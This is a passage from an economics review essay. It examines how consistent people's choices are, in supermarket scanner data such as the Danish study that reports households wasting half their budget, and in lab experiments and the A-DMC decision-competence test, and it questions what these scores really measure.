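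If consistent choosers are wealthier because they choose better, these results make it unlikely that they make those better choices mainly in the supermarket. Inconsistent people could still lose money when they shop for food, and other researchers have tried to measure how much.

### A few per cent of the food bill

Echenique and colleagues used checkout records of 494 households from four grocery stores in a Midwestern American city, collected between 1991 and 1993. They combined all sizes of a brand into one product and all purchases within four weeks into one observation, which left 26 observations per household. Of the 494 households, 396 violated GARP at least once. The average money pump index was about 6%, or $12.80 on a typical monthly food bill of $213.

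The 6% is the average size of a violation, as a share of spending in the months involved. It does not mean that a trader could take $12.80 from these households every month, because a household had on average only about three pairs of conflicting months out of a possible 325. A trader who exploited all three pairs would make roughly 3 × 6% × $426 ≈ $77 over the two years, or 1.4% of the household's food spending.

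Even this estimate of inconsistency may be too high, because the researchers knew the shelf prices but not always what people paid, mainly because of coupons. Echenique and colleagues found that price errors as large as typical coupon discounts could explain every violation in the data, even if every household were perfectly consistent. Their test leans towards finding people consistent, but even when they assumed errors a fifth as large, it rejected consistency in only about 5% of cases.

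The Denver households that Dean and Martin studied looked even more consistent. The least consistent record needed deletions worth only 2.68% of spending, compared with an average of 0.16%.

Dean and Martin's households were somewhat more consistent than random choosers. In Echenique and colleagues' data, however, random choice looks more rational than real shopping, since only three or four of 494 simulated random choosers violated GARP, far fewer than the real households. This is probably because a random chooser who spreads money over many brands gives each one a small and similar share every month. Someone who deliberately kept their budget shares constant would do much the same, and would satisfy GARP.

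### Half the budget in Denmark

Crawford and Pless (2026) give a far larger estimate in *Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?*, reporting that Danish households "appear to waste almost half their day-to-day consumption budget". They used a year of purchases by 1,664 households, in which the main shopper scanned the barcode of everything the household bought. The average CCEI was 0.508.

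Unlike the earlier researchers, Crawford and Pless treated each barcode as a separate good and each shopping day as a separate observation. The average household shopped on 129 days in 2015, spent about 181 kroner each time, and bought 488 different products over the year.

To find out whether a household's Monday basket is revealed preferred to its Thursday basket, researchers need to know what Thursday's items would have cost on Monday. But the purchase records contain a price only when the household bought the item. Households bought about eight products on a typical shopping day, so about 98% of the prices are missing.

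Crawford and Pless filled each gap with a price drawn at random from those observed for the same product. They calculated the CCEI from the completed record, repeated the procedure 1,000 times with new draws, and took the average. This gives a single estimate for each household, without upper and lower bounds on the household's true score.

### Can the figure mean what it seems to mean?

Suppose a household buys coffee for 40 kroner on a day when beer costs 20, and on another day buys beer for 40 when coffee costs 20. These two trips conflict, and the conflict disappears only when each budget shrinks by half, so the CCEI is 0.5. It stays at 0.5 even if the household's other 127 trips that year involve no conflicts. A trader could extract 40 kroner from this household, less than 0.2% of the roughly 23,000 kroner an average household in the sample spent.

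A CCEI of about 0.5 sets the upper limit on each day's waste that Polisson and Quah describe. It doesn't show how many days come close to that limit, so it doesn't mean that a household wasted half its budget. Crawford and Pless used the CCEI partly because the alternatives are too slow to compute on such long records. They add that the other indices correlate closely with it, but closely correlated indices can still give different amounts of waste. In Echenique and colleagues' data, the correlation between the money pump index and the shortfall in the CCEI also fell from 0.78 for cycles of two purchases to 0.52 when they included cycles of up to four.

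The missing prices add to the problem, because filling them in with random draws can make a consistent household look inconsistent. Suppose a household likes coffee and beer equally and always buys whichever is cheaper. On 20 days both cost 40 kroner, and it buys coffee on ten days and beer on the other ten. These choices are consistent. But the records don't contain the price of beer on the coffee days or the price of coffee on the beer days.

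Now suppose that half of all recorded purchases of each product were at the full price of 40 and half at an offer price of 20. Each missing price then has an even chance of being drawn as 20. If this happens on at least one coffee day and at least one beer day, the household appears to have made the two conflicting choices described above, and its CCEI falls to 0.5. The chance of this is (1 − 1/2¹⁰)², or about 99.8%. Nearly every draw contains this false conflict, so averaging over 1,000 draws still gives a score of almost exactly 0.5 for a household that made no mistakes.

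Real offers are usually less generous and less frequent than in this example, so the example doesn't show how much of the Danish figure is spurious. But the bias is probably in this direction. People buy more of a product when it is on offer, so offer prices are overrepresented among recorded purchases. When a household didn't buy a product, the price was probably higher than a random draw would suggest, and the shop the household visited may not have stocked the product at all.

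Crawford and Pless find that the inefficiency is related to people's psychological states, and argue that it would not be if it were just an artefact of detailed data. This is a fair argument that the score contains some information about households, but it is not evidence of how much money they waste. A score that was too high by the same amount for every household would still rank them correctly.

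### From a few per cent to a half

The studies differ most in how finely they divide goods and time.

| Study | Goods | One observation is | Observations per household | Average CCEI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dean and Martin | 3 food and drink categories | a month | 24 | 0.99 |
| Echenique and colleagues | brands in 14 categories | four weeks | 26 | 0.97 |
| Chen and colleagues | meat and vegetables | a month | 24 | 0.946 |
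| Crawford and Pless | every barcode | a shopping day | 129 | 0.508 |

Crawford and Pless think the number of observations explains most of the gap between their result and the two American ones. Adding observations can only lower the CCEI or leave it unchanged, because every old conflict remains and new ones may appear. Going from 24 observations to 129 raises the number of pairs that could conflict from 276 to 8,256.

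In the Chinese data, the average CCEI fell as more months were included, even for the same people buying the same two goods. It was at least 0.995 for the six months belonging to a single season, 0.978 or 0.986 for the 12 months of one year, depending on the year, and 0.946 for all 24 months. The apparent waste therefore rose from about 0.5% to over 5% as more of the same purchase records were included. CCEIs from different studies are hard to compare unless the records are equally long.

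Combining purchases also removes conflicts directly. If the coffee and beer trips fall in the same month, a monthly record contains one coffee and one beer, each at 40 kroner. The two trips now count as a single choice, so they can't contradict each other. If every month looks like this, the household's CCEI rises from 0.5 to 1. Crawford and Pless see this as a reason to prefer daily data, since averaging can hide real mistakes.

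But combining goods can also create conflicts. Chen and colleagues print sample records that include 1.5 kilos of meat for 45 yuan and 2 kilos for 40. By these records, the price of meat fell from 30 to 20 yuan a kilo, but the customer may have bought a better cut the first time. Similarly, a household that buys expensive beef for a holiday, and more of it than usual, will appear to buy extra meat when meat is expensive. Dean and Martin avoided this problem by assuming that everyone faced the same price for a category in a given month, but this hides real differences in the prices households paid. That may be one reason their households look so consistent.

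Neither approach gives the true cost of inconsistency. Monthly averages miss some mistakes and produce some false ones, and daily records with imputed prices probably produce far more false ones. For food, the American data suggest that inconsistency costs around 1% of spending or less, excluding mistakes within a month.

### Stockpiling, changing tastes and promotions

Even complete and accurate prices would not explain why the household bought coffee one day and beer another. Perhaps it had run out of coffee the first time and out of beer the second. What people want to buy depends on what they already have at home. Someone who stocks up on coffee when it is cheap may ignore the next offer because they still have plenty, then pay full price when it runs out.

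Crawford and Pless discuss a similar example, in which a household buys paper towels one day and soap another. They respond that their model allows a household to aim for a different level of satisfaction on each trip. This covers a household that buys a lot before a festival and little afterwards. It doesn't cover one that needs towels more than soap on Monday and the reverse on Thursday, because its ranking of the two goods has changed. Echenique and colleagues combined purchases over four weeks partly to limit this problem, but a household can easily store coffee for longer.

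Tastes can also change with the season or the occasion. Echenique and colleagues tested for seasonal changes in ice cream purchases, expecting summer and winter choices to conflict more than others. They found no such pattern. The average money pump index was 1.52% between summer and winter months, lower than the 2.16% between winter and spring.

Chen and colleagues used a more general test. They combined two sets of a person's purchases, such as those made in spring and those made in autumn, and compared the resulting fall in the CCEI with the fall from combining two random halves of the same purchases. Tastes differed between spring and both autumn and winter, between mealtimes and other hours, and between discounted and full-price purchases, but the differences were tiny. For example, combining discounted and full-price purchases lowered the CCEI by 0.033, compared with 0.030 for a random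 split.

These particular shifts in taste therefore explain very little of the inconsistency. A guest, a diet or an empty cupboard could matter much more, since they don't follow the calendar and the test can't detect them. Dean and Martin show how inconsistent a record can look when it mixes very different preferences. They pooled the purchases of 30 households, each of which could have been choosing sensibly, and treated them as one shopper. To make the combined record consistent, they had to delete revealed preferences worth about 12% of spending, against 0.16% for a single household. For pooled random choosers, the figure was only about 8%.

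Promotions are a separate problem because researchers often don't know which offers a shopper had seen. Echenique and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both used shelf prices, so in their data a purchase prompted by a discount looks like an unexplained purchase at full price.

### Do worried people shop better?

The Danish shoppers also answered questions about stress, self-control and money. People who were more stressed and anxious had higher consistency scores, as did people who worried more about their finances. A one standard deviation increase in either measure was associated with a CCEI about 0.017 higher, holding income, age, education and other characteristics constant. Crawford and Pless suggest that worried people pay closer attention to prices, at least for everyday purchases they can control. This finding is in tension with the scarcity hypothesis, the claim that lacking money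 takes up mental capacity and so worsens decisions.

The effect is small, less than a tenth of a standard deviation of the score, and all the measured characteristics together explain only about 10% of the variation between households. People answered the questions in November 2015, after most of the purchases, so the data can't show whether worry came before careful shopping.

Worried people may also score higher because of how Crawford and Pless filled in the missing prices. Suppose one household buys coffee and beer only when they are on offer for 20 kroner. When it buys one, the imputed price of the other is always 20 or 40, never less than the household paid, so its purchases can't conflict and its CCEI is 1. A household with the same tastes that sometimes pays full price will score about 0.5. If people with money worries hunt for bargains to save money, they will look more consistent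 even if their preferences are no more stable than anyone else's.

This would also fit the otherwise odd results for income and saving. Danish households with higher incomes scored slightly lower, although the difference was no longer significant once the regression included worry. People who had saved for a pension also scored lower. One would expect the opposite if the shopping score measured the ability that supposedly made consistent Dutch households wealthier. Echenique and colleagues found larger violations among poorer American households, so the direction of the link with income differs across supermarket studies.

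The Chinese data provide a rough check on the worry result because participants also took a short personality test that measured neuroticism, a tendency towards anxiety and low mood. More neurotic people were slightly less consistent in the experiment but about as consistent as others in the supermarket.

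## Slips or stable violations: testing the same people twice

The Chinese customers' supermarket scores barely repeated from one two-year period to the next. It matters whether scores from experiments are more stable, because a lasting tendency to choose inconsistently could cost someone a little money every year for decades. A low score that mostly reflects one careless evening can't explain much about why a household is poor.

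In *On the reliability of individual economic rationality measurements*, Nitsch, Lüpken and colleagues (2022) examined eight datasets with more than 1,600 participants in total. Three came from their own experiments and five from earlier ones, including the Dutch experiment.

### Minutes and months apart

In the first two experiments, people recruited online divided imaginary sums of money between themselves and their best friend, at exchange rates that changed from one choice to the next. Everyone answered in three formats: clicking on a line in a diagram (as in the Dutch experiment), moving a slider, and picking one of five listed splits. They then repeated all three formats in the same session.

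The table shows how well the CCEIs agreed, measured by an intraclass correlation, which estimates the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between people. Nitsch and colleagues follow the convention that values below 0.5 are poor, values from 0.5 to 0.75 are moderate, and higher values are good.

| Comparison | 53 people, 20 choices per test | 148 people, 40 choices per test |
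|---|---|---|
| Diagram, first and second time | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| Listed splits, first and second time | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| Slider, first and second time | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| Between formats, first time | 0.07 | 0.41 |
| Between formats, second time | 0.36 | 0.37 |

None of these figures is good. The poor agreement between formats is especially worrying, because a person's views on sharing with a friend shouldn't depend on whether they use a slider or a diagram. Part of the score seems to reflect how well people cope with a particular format.

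Five months later, 97 of the 148 people did the diagram task again. The agreement between their new and earlier scores was 0.51, about the same as the agreement between two rounds within the new session (0.52). So the test measures something that lasts for months, and a low score isn't just the result of a temporary lapse.

### Too alike or too badly measured?

Reliability is the share of the variance in measured scores that comes from differences in people's true scores rather than from error. It can be low because people hardly differ or because the errors are large. Nitsch and colleagues think people hardly differ, and they give two main reasons.

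Giving people a chance to correct slips didn't help. In the follow-up, they could revise ten randomly chosen decisions from each round. If slips were the main problem, this should have made the scores higher and more repeatable. Instead, the average CCEI fell slightly in both rounds, and the agreement between rounds fell from 0.52 to 0.44. But the marker started from a new random position each time, so people had to choose again and could slip again. Nitsch and colleagues accept that a more effective revision procedure might have improved reliability.

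The other reason is that scores varied little within a person. In tests with at least 20 choices, a person's score typically varied by about 15% of the average CCEI, which Nitsch and colleagues consider fairly small. However, 15% of a score of 0.9 is about 0.13, which is also the standard deviation of scores in the whole Dutch sample, so the variation within a person is very large compared with the differences between people.

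They also report that a person's score predicted their next score about half as accurately as the sample average did. This comparison understates how informative the score is, because it uses a noisy score as a forecast without adjusting it. If reliability is 0.5, the best simple forecast is halfway between the person's own score and the average. Its expected squared error is a quarter lower than the average's, so the score does contain some information about the person.

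The evidence therefore doesn't show which explanation is right, and both may be. But if people differ very little in consistency, it would be surprising for those differences to have a large effect on wealth.

### What the noise does to the 18% estimate

Because of this noise, the Dutch figure of 18% more wealth per standard deviation may be too low. We can roughly correct it if we know how reliable the score is.

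Nitsch and colleagues split each Dutch participant's choices into two halves and scored each half separately. The two scores agreed at 0.503. That is the reliability of a test with about 12 choices, whereas Choi and colleagues used all 25. The standard adjustment for doubling a test's length is the Spearman-Brown formula:

r(full test) = 2r / (1 + r) = 2 × 0.503 / 1.503 ≈ 0.67.

With a reliability of 0.67, a one-point difference in true consistency is associated with about 1.5 times (1/0.67) as much extra wealth as a one-point difference in the measured score. But true scores vary less than measured ones, and their standard deviation is only √0.67 ≈ 0.82 times as large. Together, the two adjustments raise the wealth difference per standard deviation from 18% to about 22% (18%/0.82).

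This calculation depends on several assumptions:

- **The errors are "classical".** They must be unrelated to people's true consistency and to their wealth. This can't be exactly right, because the CCEI has a maximum of 1. A perfectly consistent person's errors can only lower their score.
- **The regression has no other variables.** The real one does, and they absorb some of the true differences in consistency but none of the random error. Since personal characteristics explain only about 7% of the variation in scores, allowing for them raises the corrected figure only to about 23%.
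- **The score is additive.** The Spearman-Brown formula treats the full score as a sum or average of its two halves. The CCEI is neither, since it depends on the worst conflicts in the record.

The last assumption looks doubtful. The average agreement across the three formats was 0.45 with 20 choices, so the formula predicts 0.62 with 40. In the second experiment, which had different participants, it was 0.48. The five-month comparison used 80 choices on each occasion. The formula predicts agreement of about 0.68 there if people don't change, but it was only 0.51. If longer tests help as little as these results suggest, the reliability of the Dutch score is closer to 0.5 and the corrected figure is about 25%.

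All these figures are well inside the original confidence interval of roughly 3% to 33%. Dividing by 0.82 to correct for noise in the score widens that interval to about 4% to 40%. The noise is therefore no reason to dismiss the wealth result, but correcting for it doesn't make the result more certain.

### Where the contradictions come from

Even a perfectly reliable score would combine several kinds of behaviour. Some contradictions are slips between options that a person likes almost equally. Economists usually describe these with a random utility model, in which a person chooses x over y if

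u(x) − u(y) + ε > 0,

where u is the person's utility and ε is a random error. If the errors are equally large for every choice, people will often choose the worse option when the difference in utility is small and rarely when it is large.

Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Choice Stochastic?*, found this pattern in choices between lotteries. They used 20 pairs of lotteries to estimate each person's utility function and 37 other pairs to see when people contradicted themselves. Using separate pairs kept the same slips from affecting both the estimated utilities and the measure of inconsistency. People were less consistent when their estimated utilities for the two lotteries were closer. A few people like to randomise on purpose, but this didn't account for how often people switched between repeated choices.

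Other contradictions come from unfamiliarity with the task. In *Learning to Maximize Ordinal and Expected Utility, and the Indifference Hypothesis*, Dohmen and Gerasimou (2025) showed 308 people in Britain and Germany the same 15 sets of lotteries five times, without feedback. In the last round, 57.5% made choices that fit a single strict ranking, nearly twice as many as in the first. The people who learned to choose consistently had higher cognitive ability than those who didn't. A test taken only once, like the Dutch one, may therefore partly measure how quickly people get used to an odd task.

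About a quarter of the subjects were consistent in all 75 decisions when the analysis allowed them to be indifferent between some lotteries, and about half of this group needed at least one such indifference to count as consistent. Someone who likes two lotteries equally can pick one on Monday and the other on Tuesday without making a mistake. But any reversal could be explained this way, and Davidson and Marschak warned in 1959 that doing so would probably "make indifference all-pervasive". Dohmen and Gerasimou, who quote this warning, limit the problem by requiring one ranking, ties included, to fit all of a person's choices.

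### Systematic violations

People also depart from standard theory in ways that repeat. The best-known examples concern expected utility theory, which values a gamble by the average utility of its prizes, weighted by their probabilities. One of its axioms, independence, requires that if someone prefers gamble A to gamble B, they also prefer a mix of A and a third gamble to a mix of B and that same gamble in the same proportion. In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais devised pairs of gambles for which many people break this rule in a predictable direction.

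Such people can still have a CCEI of 1, because GARP requires only a stable ranking. The question is how much of the inconsistency in experiments remains once we allow for such preferences.

*Ever Since Allais* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2025) measured this with 168 students at two Californian universities. Each student made 50 choices like the Dutch ones, but with three accounts instead of two. The researchers calculated three versions of the CCEI for each student, each stricter than the last. The first allows any utility function that increases with money in each account. The second also requires the function to respect first-order stochastic dominance, and the third requires expected utility. On the first version, 63% of students scored above 0.95, compared with 28% on the second and 16% on the third.

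On average, the students' scores on the dominance version were 12.5 points below perfect (on a scale of 0 to 100), and requiring expected utility lowered them by only another 2.3 points. The first drop was larger than the second for 85% of the students. Theories that relax independence but keep a stable ranking and respect for dominance can therefore explain only a small part of what these students did.

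The third account also allowed a search for stable cycles, like the tea, coffee and juice preferences in the money pump. With only two goods, every GARP violation includes a pair of choices that contradict each other directly. With three, someone's choices could be consistent in every pair and still form a cycle. No student's did, since all 141 who violated GARP had at least one directly contradictory pair. For all but four of the 168 students, removing the direct contradictions required shrinking the budgets by exactly as much as removing all violations. These records look much more like changes of mind or errors than like stable circular preferences that a trader could exploit.

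Dembo and colleagues doubt that the errors were occasional lapses. They repeatedly drew 25 of each student's 50 choices at random and averaged the scores, and these averages correlated at least 0.97 with the scores from all 50 choices. But both measures use the same choices, so a high correlation is almost guaranteed. When Nitsch and colleagues compared separate halves of similar records, agreement was only 0.18 to 0.50.

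### When unusual tastes look like noise

Researchers sometimes measure inconsistency by assuming a particular kind of utility function, fitting it to a person's choices, and treating the remaining variation as noise. If the assumed function is wrong for that person, their stable tastes will look like errors.

Moghaddasi Kelishomi and Sgroi (2026), in *What Does Structural Noise Measure?*, show that this happens in four experiments, including the Dutch one. Their model has parameters for risk aversion, disappointment aversion and noise. They compared each person's estimated noise with how far the person's choices violated GARP and with how much worse the fit became when the utility function had to take the assumed form. Both measures predicted the noise estimate, and the second did so even among 208 people whose choices contained no detected inconsistency.

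The researchers used the other three experiments to estimate how noise estimates relate to inconsistency and poor fit, then used that relationship to predict the noise estimates of 535 Dutch participants. Inconsistency alone explained 33% of the variation, while inconsistency and poor fit together explained 82%. Much of the estimated noise in such a model may therefore be a stable taste that the model can't describe. The tremble parameter in the Dutch wealth regression could have the same problem, because it too comes from a fitted model.

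This may also be why estimated noise can be more repeatable than consistency. In the original Berkeley experiment, noise estimates from odd and even rounds correlated at 0.75, although the sample was small. The split-half agreement for the CCEI in data from that experiment was only 0.26.

### Do people think they made a mistake?

One way to separate errors from preferences is to show people their contradictions and let them decide what to change. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, did this with 110 people, mostly students. They first offered participants six rules of rational choice, including transitivity, independence and respect for dominance. If a participant accepted a rule, it determined a relevant choice for them, with real money at stake. About 85% accepted each rule, compared with about 10% for deliberately silly rules that required the opposite.

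The subjects then chose between lotteries, and those who had accepted a rule broke it about as often as those who hadn't. When the researchers pointed out these conflicts, people changed their lottery choices to fit the rule in 47% of cases, gave up the rule in 13%, and left the contradiction in place in 37%. They corrected 66% of their transitivity violations, but only 34% of their independence violations and 29% of their dominance violations. The low figure for dominance is odd because it was the most popular rule. Perhaps people didn't understand why their choice broke it, or were tired of revising.

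Two later studies make the result look less general. In *Reconsidering mistakes*, Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026) reanalysed the data and found that people corrected violations of a sensible rule clearly more often than violations of its silly opposite for only two rules: transitivity and the rule that removing an unchosen option shouldn't change the choice. For some other rules, too few people had accepted the silly version to allow much comparison. Bayle and colleagues then repeated the test of the rule about unchosen options with 451 people online. People still corrected violations of this rule more often, but only 21% of the time, against 7% for its opposite. About half of the participants had accepted the opposite rule, so many may not have been paying much attention.

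In *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) dropped the silly rules and used lotteries that gave people a possible reason to break the sensible ones. They counted a violation as a mistake if the person corrected it and ended up endorsing the rule, and as intentional if the person kept the choice and rejected the rule. Of the violations that fit one of these descriptions, about 70% were intentional. Intentional violations outnumbered mistakes for every rule except dominance.

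One of their lotteries shows what such a reason might be. A computer draws one of four outcomes:

| Chance | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 pays | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Lottery 2 pays | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries give a 20% chance of €30, but lottery 1 gives a 42% chance of €9 and lottery 2 only 38%, so lottery 1 dominates. Someone who chooses lottery 1 may still get nothing when lottery 2 would have paid €30. A person who hates that kind of regret might deliberately choose lottery 2, which costs them 36 cents on average (4% of €9).

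### Which of these would cost money?

Slips between similar options are the most visible kind of inconsistency and usually among the cheapest. Suppose that a person's errors follow the common logit form of the random utility model and that we can measure utility in euros. If one option is better by d and the errors have scale s, the person picks the worse one with probability 1/(1 + e^(d/s)). With s equal to €1, the results are:

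| Difference in value | Chance of picking the worse option | Chance of choosing differently on two occasions | Average loss per choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| €0.10 | 48% | 50% | €0.05 |
| €1 | 27% | 39% | €0.27 |
| €5 | 0.7% | 1.3% | €0.03 |

The person contradicts themselves most when the options differ by 10 cents, but loses only 5 cents on average each time. The average loss never exceeds 28 cents, whatever the difference. Someone can therefore contradict themselves often on a consistency test and lose very little. But this maximum grows with the size of the errors. If someone comparing mortgages makes errors on a scale of €1,000, they could lose up to €280 on average from a single choice.

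People are no worse off for switching between equally good options, or for having stable tastes that a researcher's model fails to describe. Violating the independence axiom doesn't obviously make someone worse off in a single choice either, since they may be taking the gamble they prefer. A money pump requires a stable circular preference, and the Californian students' choices show little sign of one.

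Repeated dominated choices are more likely to cost people money, because the person loses some each time and the losses add up. This happens even when the choice is intentional, although someone who wants to avoid regret may think it worth the money. Inconsistency is also likely to be costly in unfamiliar decisions with high stakes. Dohmen and Gerasimou's subjects became more consistent by seeing the same options repeatedly, but most people choose a mortgage or a pension plan only a few times in their lives.

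## Decision-making competence scores and bad life events

Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Fischhoff gave 360 people in Pittsburgh the Adult Decision-Making Competence battery (A-DMC) and asked which of 41 bad outcomes, from missing a flight to going bankrupt, they had experienced. In *Individual Differences in Adult Decision-Making Competence* (2007), they reported that people who did better on the test had avoided more of these outcomes. But the A-DMC measures much more than consistency, so the result doesn't show that inconsistency caused the bad outcomes.

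### Six tasks, two of them about consistency

In the framing task, people answer 14 pairs of questions that differ only in wording. In one pair, they judge whether the government should let a company advertise a condom as an effective way to lower the risk of AIDS. The condom has a 5% failure rate in one question and a 95% success rate in the other, which comes later. The more a person's two answers within each pair differ, the lower their score.

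The risk task tests whether people's probability estimates are consistent. For example, people estimate their chance of having a car accident while driving in the next year and, separately, their chance of driving without one. The two answers should add up to 100%. Someone who answers 30% and 90% should be willing to pay up to 30 cents for a bet that pays $1 if they have an accident, and up to 90 cents for one that pays $1 if they don't. Together the bets cost $1.20 and always pay $1, so inconsistent beliefs can lose someone money just as inconsistent preferences can in a money pump. But the mistake may reflect trouble with percentages. UBC Sauder's catalogue entry for the test, *Adult - Decision Making Competence*, describes this task as a measure of "probability numeracy".

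Two other tasks test accuracy. In one, people judge 34 statements, such as "Alcohol causes dehydration", as true or false and say how sure they are. Someone who is 80% sure on average but right only 65% of the time loses 15 points out of 100. In the other, people estimate how many of their peers would say that each of 16 bad behaviours, such as stealing, is sometimes OK. A person can be badly overconfident, or wrong about their peers, without contradicting themselves.

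A fifth task tests skill at applying a decision rule. People see a table of ratings for five DVD players and pick the one that a given rule selects. In an example from *Decision-Making Competence* (Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Fischhoff, 2020), Lisa wants the player with the highest average rating. Finding it takes careful reading and some arithmetic, and the answer doesn't depend on the test-taker's own preferences.

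The sunk cost task is harder to classify. In one question, you have paid $100 towards a $200 ring when another shop offers the same ring for $90. Paying the remaining $100 is a dominated choice if you care only about the ring and the money. Other questions are less clear-cut, such as whether to finish a dessert when you are full.

The designers also tried a seventh task, which resembled the choice experiments more closely. People chose between $50 for sure and a coin flip for $100, both as a single gamble and as the second stage of a longer one. Their choices in the two versions should have matched. The designers dropped the task because it had low reliability and validity.

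The overall score is the average of the six remaining tasks, each put on the same scale, so the two consistency tasks make up only a third of it. In *Robustness of Decision-Making Competence* (2018), Parker, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues looked for a common factor in the task scores of 214 thirty-year-olds. This factor accounted for about 71% of the variation in the DVD-player task, but only 16% in the framing task and 13% in the risk task. The correlation between the two consistency tasks was just 0.11, so there is little sign here of a general tendency to be consistent.

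### Forty-one things that can go wrong

The list of bad outcomes is called the Decision Outcome Inventory (DOI). People report whether each outcome has happened to them in the last ten years. For 35 of the 41 outcomes, they first say whether the outcome could have happened to them. For example, only people who have taken a plane trip can count as having avoided missing a flight.

The 2007 score gives rare outcomes more weight, on the assumption that they are worse. Parker and colleagues say that each weight is the reciprocal of the outcome's frequency, so an outcome that happened to 5% of people would count ten times as much as one that happened to 50%. But Geisler and Allwood (2015) say in *Competence and Quality in Real-Life Decision Making* that the weight is the share of people who avoided the outcome, so the rarer outcome would count only about twice as much. The choice of formula matters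 little for ranking people, since the weighted score correlates at 0.92 with a simple percentage.

The researchers recruited participants aged 18 to 88 through social-service and other community organisations, and 74% of them were women. The correlation between A-DMC scores and avoiding bad outcomes was 0.29, so the test accounted for about 8% of the variation. That is not much, but life outcomes are hard to predict. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes* (2026) reports poor predictions for 484 outcomes, even with far more information about each person.

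*Negative decision outcomes are more common among people with lower decision-making competence* (Parker, Bruine de Bruin and Fischhoff, 2015) examined each of the 41 outcomes separately. On average, people in the lower-scoring half had experienced 32.3% of the outcomes that could have happened to them, compared with 24.8% in the higher-scoring half. The odds ratios in the table show how the odds of an outcome change when the A-DMC score is one standard deviation higher, so a ratio of 0.25 means the odds are a quarter as high.

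| Outcome | Lower half | Higher half | Odds ratio | After controls for age and socioeconomic status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evicted before the lease ran out | 23.6% | 3.4% | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Electricity, cable, gas or water cut off for late payment | 27.9% | 4.6% | 0.38 | 0.55 |
| Mortgage or loan foreclosed | 12.9% | 2.9% | 0.28 | 0.37 |
| Declared bankruptcy | 12.2% | 5.9% | 0.55 | 0.92 |
| Rent or mortgage at least two weeks late | 31.6% | 19.4% | 0.70 | 0.99 |
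| Diagnosed with type 2 diabetes | 9.5% | 4.7% | 0.61 | 0.75 |
| Missed a flight | 14.7% | 7.3% | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| Over $5,000 in credit card debt | 30.1% | 43.6% | 1.43 | 1.49 |

With the controls, the link with bankruptcy nearly disappears and the link with late rent disappears entirely, but the link with eviction hardly changes. Overall, the standardised coefficient falls by over 40%, from −0.26 to −0.15. Almost all of that drop comes from controlling for socioeconomic status, which had a correlation of about 0.5 with the A-DMC.

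The paper reports that 23 of the 41 outcomes were significantly more likely among low scorers before these controls and 12 after them, although its abstract says that most were significantly more likely even after the controls. Twelve is still far more than the one or two significant differences one would expect by chance among 41 unrelated outcomes in any given two-sided test.

The remaining link could also be partly due to status. For this analysis, the researchers inferred each person's status from the organisation that had recruited them, rather than measuring income or wealth. Controlling for such a crude measure can remove only some of the effect of being poor. But controlling for status may also overcorrect, because bad decisions can themselves make people poor. The same concern applies to controlling for liquidity in the Icelandic payday loan study.

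### Is it just intelligence?

A-DMC scores are closely related to ordinary test scores. In the 2007 study, they had a correlation of 0.61 with scores on Raven's matrices, a reasoning test, and 0.50 with scores on a reading comprehension test. *General Mental Ability and Decision-Making Competence* concludes that A-DMC scores are "largely indistinguishable" from general mental ability.

Other tests of rational judgement overlap less with intelligence. Burgoyne, Hambrick and Engle (*Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence*, 2021) tested 331 people and estimated a correlation of 0.54 between underlying rational ability and intelligence. They also found that only some of their rationality tests measured a common ability.

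In their 2020 review, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues reply that the A-DMC still predicted bad outcomes in the 2007 study after they controlled for Raven's scores, reading, socioeconomic status and demographics. At first sight, intelligence seems unlikely to explain the link. According to UBC Sauder's *Decision Outcome Inventory (DOI)*, Raven's scores had a correlation of only 0.13 with avoiding bad outcomes, so holding them constant would lower the A-DMC's correlation only from 0.29 to 0.27.

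But this leaves out age. Older people tend to do worse on reasoning tests, yet those in Pittsburgh reported far fewer bad outcomes, so ignoring age makes reasoning ability look less useful than it is. Suppose age correlates at 0.36 with avoiding bad outcomes, which is close to what the 2015 analysis implies, and at −0.4 with Raven's scores, which is only an assumption. Among people of the same age, Raven's would then predict bad outcomes about as well as the A-DMC (0.32 against 0.30). With both age and Raven's held constant, the A-DMC's correlation with avoiding bad outcomes would be about 0.11.

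A link that small could easily come from ability that Raven's doesn't measure, the same problem as with the reflection test in the Dutch study. The controls in the 2007 study therefore make it less likely that intelligence explains the whole link, but they don't rule it out.

Bruine de Bruin and colleagues also point out that the DVD-player task is more closely related to reasoning ability than the sunk cost task is, and that older people do worse on the first but better on the second. The researchers suggest that motivation, experience and emotional control also contribute to the scores. This is a good reason to think that the A-DMC measures more than intelligence, but it doesn't make inconsistency a more likely cause of the bad outcomes, because any of these other traits could explain them.

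Parker and colleagues say in the 2015 paper that results for the separate tasks broadly follow the overall pattern, so the two consistency tasks may each predict bad outcomes. But both are correlated with the DVD-player task (0.35 for framing and 0.28 for risk among the thirty-year-olds), so they could predict bad outcomes even if consistency had no effect. A convincing test would compare people who do equally well on the other tasks.

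### Unequal risks and a single reporter

The filter questions show only whether an outcome was possible, not how likely it was. Someone who flies every week has far more chances to miss a flight than someone who has flown once. A tenant who loses a job through bad luck is more likely to be evicted if they have no savings.

People with higher decision-making competence scores were more likely to have owed over $5,000 on credit cards, perhaps because banks were more willing to lend them that much. Credit card debt can therefore be a misleading measure of bad decisions, since the filter question asks only whether a person has ever had a credit card, not what their limit was.

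Parker and colleagues accept that poorer people may face harder decisions and have less money to limit the damage. They therefore control for age and status, and treat the remaining association between competence scores and each outcome as a guide to how far people can control that outcome. From this, they conclude that good decisions can do most to prevent eviction, foreclosure, speeding tickets, school suspension and quitting a job within a week. This conclusion seems too strong, because people of the same age and status can still differ in health, family support or luck.

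Some of the outcomes may not be mistakes. As Parker and colleagues note, a divorce can be the best way out of a bad marriage, or the other spouse's decision. Geisler and Allwood criticize the inventory more broadly for ignoring people's reasons and how they feel about the results. In their survey of 175 Swedes, people who had avoided more bad outcomes reported fewer daily hassles (a correlation of −0.31), but they were not significantly more satisfied with their lives (0.125). The sample was too small to rule out a modest link with satisfaction.

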